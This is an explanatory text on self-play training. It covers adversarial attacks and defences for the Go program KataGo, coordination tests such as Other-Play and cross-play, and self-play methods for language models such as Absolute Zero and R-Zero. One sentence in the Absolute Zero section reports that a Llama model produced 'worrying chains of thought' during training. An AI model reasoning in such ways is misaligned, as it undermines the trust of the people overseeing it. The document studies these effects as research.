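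People can use the adversary's strategy without copying its exact moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring himself. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several of the best Go programs.

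KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had studied its play closely, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about five weeks on 64 GPUs and 14% of the compute used to train its target.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding examples of the ring to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a program that beats the old adversary may have learned to counter only that adversary's attack.

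| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
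| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues judge the December 2023 network to be superhuman at 64 visits, and every search setting in the table is far above that. The vision transformer is weaker and needs tens of thousands of visits to play at a comparable level.

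#### Added positions

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Wu later added positions that players had discovered, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

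The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training, but it also lost to a new cyclic attack. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same experiments, reports that the attack's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when the network's search increased from 4,096 visits to 65,536. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, longer ring and won most of its games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

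They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. A dead group of the adversary's stones then comes back to life. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu writes that the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when he changes the rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralized from the many games in which the same shape is harmless.

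#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A fixed list of positions covers only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the adversary until it won again or used up its computing budget.

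Each defender, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games against them. This was progress by the standards of the previous section, since each side beat older versions of the other instead of cycling through strategies.

The ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute as the defender. A new adversary that had never played the earlier defenders won 81% at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. Both used rings that differed from earlier ones in size, position and what was inside them. A human who can answer one ring can easily answer the others, but the defenders seem to have learned each variation almost separately.

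Finding attacks in the arms race also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A developer who wants to train against hundreds of attacks therefore needs a way to produce them with less computing.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that might fail for a ring stretching across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate any two points on the board directly.

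The program reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, but an adapted cyclic attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might do better.

### Is self-play to blame?

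With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program has little incentive to explore when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one, and their games never test their learned rule for judging groups in the case where it fails.

More specifically, Wu argues that fights between groups of stones vary enormously in the size of the groups, the space inside them and the number of moves needed to capture them. Self-play covers the ordinary varieties reasonably well, but rings are rare, so the network has too little data to learn them and does not apply enough of what it learns from ordinary fights. On this account, each adversary finds one or two of the network's many gaps more or less by accident and leaves the rest unexplored.

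Self-play determines which positions a network rarely sees, but training on human games can also leave out rings. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks for full-size Go on one million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They had each network play the original adversary from 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. The attack succeeded against an ordinary convolutional network in 70% of 720 games. People also rarely build such rings against each other, so this result fits Wu's point about rare data better than the idea of a fault peculiar to self-play.

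The other network in that experiment alternated convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, and it lost to the attack in only 24% of games, so network design seems to matter too. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested had performed much better against old attacks than against new ones.

To isolate the effect of self-play, someone would have to train two Go programs with the same network and amount of computing, one by plain self-play and one against a varied population, then attack both equally hard. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and the method behind DeepNash as alternatives, but did not test them. Their results do not rule out that the problem lies in deep learning more generally.

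### KataGo in 2026

In summer 2026, KataGo released a new network design based on transformers. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, promises significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but the announcement gives no results against an adversary. Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows why stronger average play does not establish that a network can resist one. The latest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, before the new design was released.

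In a match the same year, Shin Jinseo, the world's top professional, beat KataGo two games to one, apparently without using a cyclic attack. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he received a two-stone handicap and extra time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Although Shin won, the match measures how far KataGo is ahead in ordinary play. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten a KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

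### Why cooperation needs a different test

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. A program that has found an equilibrium therefore has this guarantee even against unfamiliar opponents who play oddly. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because a partner's unexpected move can lower both players' scores.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

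Suppose self-play happens to start with lever 3 at a share of 12% and lever 7 at 10%. The partner is a copy, so lever 3 earns 0.12 on average and lever 7 earns 0.10. Under the replicator equation, lever 3's share grows relative to lever 7's, which raises lever 3's reward further. The policy ends up choosing lever 3 every time and gets a perfect score with its copy.

Another training run may settle just as firmly on lever 7. The choice of lever is a convention that works only when both partners make the same choice, so each policy scores 1 with itself and 0 with the other. If each run settles on one of the nine best levers at random, two runs settle on the same lever one time in nine, and their average joint score is about 0.11.

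Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to measure how much their scores drop with unfamiliar partners. The runs can use the same program and settings and differ only in their random starting points. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows that the agents have learned conventions that partners from other runs do not share.

### Hanabi

Hanabi, the standard test for cooperation with hidden information, is a card game in which players build five colored stacks in ascending order. As Sokota and colleagues describe it, players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a partner a limited hint about the partner's cards, discards a card, or tries to add one to a stack. The maximum score is 25. Records such as the one Ataraxos set usually come from teams whose members trained together.

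A hint can carry more than its literal meaning. Two agents might learn that a hint about red cards means "play your newest card" and a hint about blue ones means "discard your oldest", while another pair might learn the reverse. In the standard scoring for research, a team that makes three illegal plays gets zero, so misunderstood hints can lose the team all its points as well as waste turns.

Hu and colleagues tested agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method at the time. These agents averaged about 24 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same program.

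### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues address this with Other-Play, which trains each agent with a partner that sees the game under different labels. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score of a team of two policies, and let φ be a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as a swap of two colors in Hanabi. Ordinary self-play chooses the policy π that maximizes J(π, π), while Other-Play chooses the one that maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings.

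In the lever game, the nine levers with a reward of 1 are interchangeable. If a policy always chooses lever 3, its relabelled copy chooses each of the nine with equal probability, so the policy scores 1/9 on average. The lever with a reward of 0.9 is unique, so relabelling doesn't change it, and a policy that chooses it scores 0.9 every time. Agents trained with Other-Play therefore score a tenth less than in self-play, but they choose the same lever even when trained separately.

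In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colors separately for each player during training. If one agent hints at red to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see a hint about blue, so the two cannot settle on a code that depends on particular colors. Other-Play raised the cross-play score from about 2.5 to about 15, with almost no loss in self-play. Also training the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to about 22. This prediction task improved cross-play even without Other-Play, so the color shuffling does not explain all of the improvement.

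Twenty people also played with the agents. They averaged about 16 points with an Other-Play agent and about 9 with an ordinary self-play agent.

Other-Play works only on labels that the developer knows to be interchangeable. The numbers on Hanabi cards aren't interchangeable, because each stack must start with a 1, so agents can still give number hints arbitrary meanings. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having each agent interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed, known policy had chosen them. If that policy moves at random, the agent learns only the literal content of a hint, because a random player doesn't choose hints to convey anything else.

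The method can then repeat this step, now assuming that past moves came from the policy it has just learned. The agents now treat a hint as something a sensible player chose to give, and every run develops nearly the same conventions in the same order. The first level averaged about 21 points in both self-play and cross-play, and the fourth about 24 in both. Each generation inherits its conventions from a known starting point, which removes most of the chance from which conventions the agents adopt.

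### Overcooked and human partners

Agents that agree with each other may still be hard for people to work with. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. If they don't coordinate, they get in each other's way.

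Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and trained two models to imitate them, each on a separate half of the recordings. The first served as a training partner, and the second stood in for an unfamiliar human during testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human stand-in. Their strategies depended on a partner following the same efficient routine, and they could get stuck if the partner did not step aside when the routine required it. Agents trained with the first model cooperated better with the stand-in and, overall, with real people.

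This remedy needs recordings of people for each task. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed fictitious co-play as a substitute. The developer first trains several self-play agents from different random starting points, saving each one at the beginning, partway through and at the end of its training. The developer then freezes these checkpoints and trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them.

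The separate runs give the new agent partners with different conventions, and the old checkpoints add partners with different levels of skill. The range of skill matters because a person may be slow or new to the game. When Strouse and colleagues left out the early checkpoints, the agent did worse. With human partners, the full method scored higher than ordinary self-play, a population that trained together, and an agent trained with a human imitation model. The human partners also preferred working with it.

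One run may supply enough old checkpoints to train against in a competitive game. In a cooperative game, all the later checkpoints of one run may share the same convention, so the developer needs several runs.

More recently, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play with a single partner across a vast number of automatically generated kitchens. A routine memorized for one kitchen doesn't help in the next, so the agents have to learn habits that work more widely, such as keeping out of their partner's way. These agents cooperated better with people than agents trained with the comparison methods, including in kitchens they had not seen. The brittleness of partners trained by self-play may therefore come more from training in one unchanging environment than from self-play itself.

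### Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and write their orders in secret. A player can rarely advance without support from another, and any ally may break an agreement. Researchers often study a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, the same approach produced a style incompatible with that of agents trained from human games. A lone DORA agent did poorly among human-like agents, although it had reached a high standard by training against copies of itself.

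The two-player version is zero-sum, so a player who learns any equilibrium is safe against any opponent. The seven-player version can have several incompatible equilibria, each a stable way for all seven players to play, with its own expectations about who supports whom. An agent that follows one equilibrium while the other six players follow another does not have the protection it would have in the two-player version.

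Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) therefore tied their next agent, Diplodocus, to human play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a policy h to imitate people. The agent then looked for a policy π with a high value of

expected score − λ KL(π, h).

The agent ignores human habits when λ is near zero and merely copies them when λ is very large. The penalty has the same form as those that damp cycles in Stratego programs, but Diplodocus keeps the human reference because it must stay near the particular equilibrium its human opponents are playing.

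In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating. The comparison with DORA is not perfectly controlled because the two projects differed in other ways, but it supports the view that DORA, which was trained from scratch, lacked familiarity with its opponents more than skill.

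### When agents stop speaking English

Words are conventions too, and self-play can change what they mean. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to get better deals.

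When both agents updated at the same time, their messages drifted from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so an agent gained nothing by writing proper English if its partner understood another code equally well. Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by freezing one agent and mixing further imitation of human dialogues into the other's training.

Language drift can affect grammar, meaning or both. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) separated these effects in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, using a game in which one agent translates French into English and another translates that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. An English language model can be used to penalize odd sentences, but a fluent sentence may still differ in meaning from the French original. They got the best results by combining this penalty with a test of whether the English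 sentence matched a picture.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead changed what each generation inherits. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, a copy of the current agent practices the task for a while and becomes the teacher. The agent it was copied from becomes the student, learns to imitate the teacher's messages, and then starts the next round. The student learns regular features of the teacher's language more easily than accidental ones, so much of the drift does not pass to the next generation.

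Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages. Reinforcement learning shaped its choice of moves, with a penalty for departing from human play. A separate language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote text to fit the planned moves, so self-play never rewarded it for inventing a code. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

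### Choosing a test and reading the result

An adversary that wins proves that the program has a weakness, and its games show what the weakness is, but an adversary's failure is much weaker evidence that the program has none. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, a new adversary trained against the final defender stopped improving at a 4% win rate when the defender used 4,096 visits. A second new adversary also failed when the defender used a lot of search. The ninth adversary in the series won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, but a developer who had seen only the two failures might have concluded that enough search made the program safe.

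A report of a failed attack should state how long the adversary trained, where it started and how much the target searched. Several attempts from different starting points are better evidence than one long attempt, since training can get stuck. In the KataGo experiments, training from an early, less specialized checkpoint led to the gift attack, whereas continuing from a finished cyclic adversary produced more cyclic attacks.

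Finding the passing trick took 20 GPU-days, while finding the cyclic attack took more than 2,000. Each new defence also requires a new attack, so a developer who tests every release must repeat the search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a first check that takes less compute and needs no training. It uses a quality-diversity archive to search for situations in which a policy fails. This can expose mistakes quickly, but a developer must still find out whether an opponent can create those situations in a real game.

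Cross-play adds little computing if a developer already trains several copies to check that results are repeatable. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so playing 1,000 games per pair takes 45,000 games. If the developer has only one run, training the other nine takes most of the added computing.

The average can hide how the agents differ. Suppose five of the ten runs learn one convention and five learn another, and a pair scores 24 if its conventions match and 0 if they do not. The average over all pairs is 10.7, a score that no pair gets. The full table would show two groups whose members score 24 with each other, and the developer could then train a new agent with partners from both.

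A high cross-play score can also overstate how well an agent works with new partners, because all the agents come from the same program and may share its biases. Hu and colleagues' best agents scored about 22 with one another, whereas teams of one agent and one person averaged about 16. Some of that gap comes from human error, which a useful partner has to cope with anyway. If an agent is meant to work with people, the developer eventually has to test it with people, including beginners, and record each person's first game separately, because players won't yet have learned the agent's habits.

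## Self-play in language models

A language model can play games against a copy of itself, as Go programs do, or write its own practice problems. The rules of a game determine who wins, but when one copy of the model (the proposer) writes tasks and another (the solver) answers them, the training program needs some other way to check the answers.

Both methods aim to replace the human-written problems and answers that developers normally use to train reasoning with reinforcement learning. Most experiments start from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Most results also come from small language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to the strongest systems.

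### Games between copies of one model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, all of which are zero-sum. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and they used policy gradients to train both the reasoning and the moves, with the game's result as the only reward.

The two sides of a game often have unequal chances, so the program keeps a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result before updating the model. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win worth +1 counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. When Liu and colleagues removed these separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general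 reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

With the averages in place, playing games improved the models' results on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, although the training contained no questions of this kind. The table compares self-play with imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
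| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The last two models, which had already been through further training, gained the least. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from learning to give an orderly answer, which other training can also teach. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the four-billion-parameter model to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about one percentage point.

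Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. When the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but reasoning improved less than in self-play. Throughout training, the self-play model won about 51% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. As in any self-play, this score is weak evidence of progress, so the case for self-play depends on the outside benchmarks.

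To find out what carried over from games to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they do not show that the games caused the change.

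### Tasks that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both proposer and solver. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and a Python interpreter checks the solver's answer by running the program. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, the input is 5 and the output is 13. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 13, or write a program that turns 5 into 13.

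The proposer's prompt contains a few earlier tasks and a request to write something different. The solver then attempts each new task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposer's reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a task solved four times and 0.875 for a task solved once. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do.

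Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The training tasks were all about code, but the 7B coding model's average on mathematics rose by 15.2 points. The larger models gained more, which is encouraging for the method, but three sizes are too few to predict results at a much larger scale.

The training can still cause other problems when the answer key is correct. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought during this training.

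### R-Zero, step by step

For many questions, no program can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. It uses the solver's own answers in place of an outside check.

First, the program freezes the solver and trains the proposer. The proposer writes a question, and the solver answers it several times. The program groups matching answers and calculates s, the share in the largest group. As Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, write it, the proposer's reward for difficulty is

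min(s, 1 − s).

If five of ten answers agree, the reward is 0.5, the maximum. If nine agree, it is 0.1. If all ten are different, the largest group has one member and the reward is also 0.1.

An even split suits the solver's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer earns the same reward, none is above average and the solver learns nothing from the question. Rewards of 0 or 1 vary most when half the answers earn 1.

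The program then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups questions in the same batch by how much of their wording overlaps, and gives each question a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. If 20 of 100 questions are close variants of one another, each receives a penalty of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 1, a perfectly split question in that group scores 0.3 instead of 0.5.

Next, the program freezes the proposer and trains the solver. The proposer writes a new set of questions, and the program keeps those with intermediate agreement among the solver's answers. It treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct, rewards the solver for matching it, and then returns to training the proposer.

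Li and colleagues found that three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 49.07 for a 4B model and from 49.18 to 54.69 for an 8B model.

It isn't clear that the 50% target matters much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero's proposer a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and final accuracy fell by 2%. The solver may also split evenly between two answers because a question leaves out a necessary fact, rather than because the question is usefully difficult. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, says the solver's uncertainty is often an unreliable guide to whether a problem will teach tool use.

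### How a vote can reinforce a mistake

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about the sum of the solutions of √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives the candidates 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. A solver that doesn't check the candidates adds them and answers 1.

Suppose the solver makes this mistake half the time, answers correctly 30% of the time and gives scattered wrong answers the other 20%. A vote over many samples then picks the wrong answer, 1, as the answer key. The table shows what happens if the solver follows the multiplying rule from rock-paper-scissors, with a reward of 1 for matching the key and 0 otherwise.

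| Answer | Before training | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shared mistake) | 50% | 75% | 93.75% |
| 3 (correct) | 30% | 15% | 3.75% |
| Anything else | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |

Agreement has risen from 50% to nearly 94%, so by the program's measure the solver has almost mastered the question, but its accuracy has fallen from 30% to below 4%. If the correct answer had started at 50% and the wrong one at 30%, the same process would have raised accuracy to nearly 94%. Voting strengthens whichever answer is most common, so training improves the solver only if that answer is usually correct. A promotion gate such as HeirCommit would detect the drop in accuracy only if its answer key did not contain the same mistake.

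Majority voting can also pick the wrong answer when the solver is only slightly more likely to give the correct one. If the solver gives the correct answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 45%, a majority of 11 votes will be wrong about 37% of the time.

Wei and colleagues measured how often the solvers' vote was right with Qwen3-8B-Base. In each round, they compared the votes on 200 questions with answers that people had verified. In ordinary self-play, the vote was right on 83% of questions after the first round and 65% after the fifth. Harder questions in later rounds could explain part of the decline.

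Their system, DiagEvo, reduced the problem with a separate language model that compares solutions that reach different answers, records where their reasoning first diverges, and stores the apparent cause of the error. The proposer then writes questions that target recurring causes. This raised the accuracy of the vote on the same questions from the fifth round from 65% to 72%.

DiagEvo also discards a question unless the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, which raised the figure to 75%. This filter removes questions with close votes, but it still keeps those where a wrong answer leads by a large enough ratio. In the square root example, the wrong answer leads by 50% to 30%, a ratio of 1.67, so the question would pass.

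*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding questions on which several versions of the solver reach different majority answers. This could expose a mistake that only some versions make. If all the versions inherited the same mistake from their base model, they would give the same wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to reward.

### Questions that only look different

R-Zero's gains did not last in Li and colleagues' experiments. The 4B model's mathematics average fell from about 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, close to its starting value. The 8B model's average fell to 53.1. Wei and colleagues found a smaller decline in their own version of unguided self-play, from 69.5% after three rounds to 68.0% after seven on a different set of mathematics tests.

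Li and colleagues blame repetition that R-Zero's penalty does not measure. As training continued, the questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly required the same skills, even though the falling penalty suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to an earlier one at first and 84% later.

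R-Zero's penalty compares only questions in the same batch, so it can miss this repetition if the proposer writes the same varied set in every round. It also compares only their wording, so it can miss differently worded questions that reduce to the same two equations, such as one about 20 chickens and rabbits with 56 legs and another about 20 motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels.

Li and colleagues' system, R-Diverse, has a language model translate each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names. The program for the chickens and rabbits is then almost identical to the one for the motorcycles and cars. A second model turns each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar lists.

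The system stores the embeddings of questions that had a suitable level of agreement and compares new questions with the whole store. It penalizes a question for resembling any one past question too closely, and for resembling the store too much on average. Let m be the highest similarity and a the average. The penalty is

½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25).

For a question with m = 0.8 and a = 0.35, the total is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The average matters because a question can differ from every past question and still fall within a heavily practiced topic.

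The memory also helps the solver keep old skills. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, much as a game program plays some of its games against old opponents. The proposer, however, has to propose questions that differ from those in the memory.

After five rounds of R-Diverse, the 4B model averaged 52.59 on mathematics, up from 42.58 before training. After three rounds, R-Diverse had reached 50.68 and R-Zero 49.07, a difference of about 1.6 points. The rest of R-Diverse's final lead came from two more rounds of training without a decline. Removing the memory lowered the final average to 49.62, and removing the skill-based comparison lowered it to 50.50. The 8B model reached 56.46.

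Scores on some benchmarks fell, which these averages don't show. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the 8B model's score fell from 16.67 to 12.19. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop may be noise, but it is a reason to publish results for each benchmark.

Li and colleagues also tested every solver on 200 questions from each round, using answers supplied by GPT-4o. The original model correctly answered 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39.0% of the fifth's, so the questions had become harder. The final solver correctly answered 60.5% and 50.5% of the same two sets. If training had only cycled through the same abilities, the solver would not have improved on both. However, GPT-4o's answers may contain errors.

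### Losing variety while improving

A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from many options, so it has an entropy like any other policy. If the model divides its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.06. The average entropy over whole answers measures how much variety the model has left to learn from.

Chae and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters under Absolute Zero, and entropy fell in both, a pattern known as entropy collapse. When they froze the proposer role in the 3B model and trained only the solver role, entropy stayed higher. They argue that because the two roles share one network, training both puts twice as much pressure on it to concentrate on successful outputs.

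Freezing the proposer is not necessarily a good remedy, however. The standard proposer wrote harder questions over training. In DiagEvo, which uses separate networks, freezing the proposer lowered the mathematics average by 3.8 points. Chae and colleagues found that the proposer role kept more entropy than the solver role, and they suggest rewarding varied proposals or adding an entropy bonus.

Language models can also lose variety without self-play. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They collected positions from random games and used a solver to find the best moves. The model never learned from playing itself, so the loss of variety they observed is not evidence about self-play training.

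Their experiment helps to separate necessary narrowing from waste. Suppose a position has six legal moves and two of them are equally good. A model that always plays one of the two is perfectly accurate and has zero entropy, but a model that alternates between them is just as accurate and has one bit of entropy. In general, if a position has n legal moves, k of them best, and the model plays a best move with probability p, its entropy can be at most

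h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. In the position with six moves, a model that is 80% accurate could have up to 1.92 bits.

The fine-tuned models fell well below this ceiling, often early in training and before they played well. Asking a model to reason before moving also lowered its entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without making it more accurate. Training on all the best moves in each position, instead of just one, preserved more variety. Imitation training like this often comes before reinforcement learning, so a model could start self-play with little variety left in its moves.

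### One attempt or a hundred

Lost variety matters little if a model has one chance to answer, but it can matter a great deal if the model has many. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, they generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of these:

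1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 40% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 5 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

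With one attempt, the trained model does more than twice as well as the base model, but it can never solve the second problem, which the base model solves in most sets of 100 attempts.

Chae and colleagues compared models trained by Absolute Zero with their base models on two coding benchmarks and AIME. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show whether self-play reduced what the models could eventually solve. Chae and colleagues think the drop was smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the proposer keeps changing the problems. They cite work by Liang and colleagues suggesting that varied problems help sustain gains in pass@k.

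A high pass@k is also weak evidence of reasoning when the answers are easy to guess. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,000 times per problem would solve about 63% of the problems. Code that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to guess.

### Does self-play only reweight what the model knows?

Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what Absolute Zero can achieve. The solver earns rewards only for answers it produces, so training can never make a solution more common if the base model gives it zero probability, just as the replicator equation cannot introduce a strategy missing from the population. On this argument, the proposer can change which problems the solver practices but not which solutions it can find.

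Taken literally, the argument rules out very little, because a language model's softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero. The argument is more serious in practice. If a solution has a probability of one in ten billion, a training run that draws a million samples has about a one in 10,000 chance of producing it.

Training on easier problems can help a solver reach a solution to a harder one. Suppose the harder problem takes ten steps, and the solver gets each step right 10% of the time. A proposer could write ten simpler problems, one for each step. The solver would succeed on each about one time in ten, which is often enough to learn. If training raised the success rate on every step to 90%, the full solution would appear in about 35% of attempts.

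Each update in this example reweights something the base model could already do, but together the updates produce a solution that the base model would almost never have found. The example assumes that the proposer finds the right simpler problems and that the solver can combine the steps, and either assumption may be false. The gains reported for R-Zero and R-Diverse don't show whether this happens in practice, because the benchmarks measure average performance on a single attempt. A direct test would check whether a trained model regularly solves problems that its base model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

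### Learning from random weights

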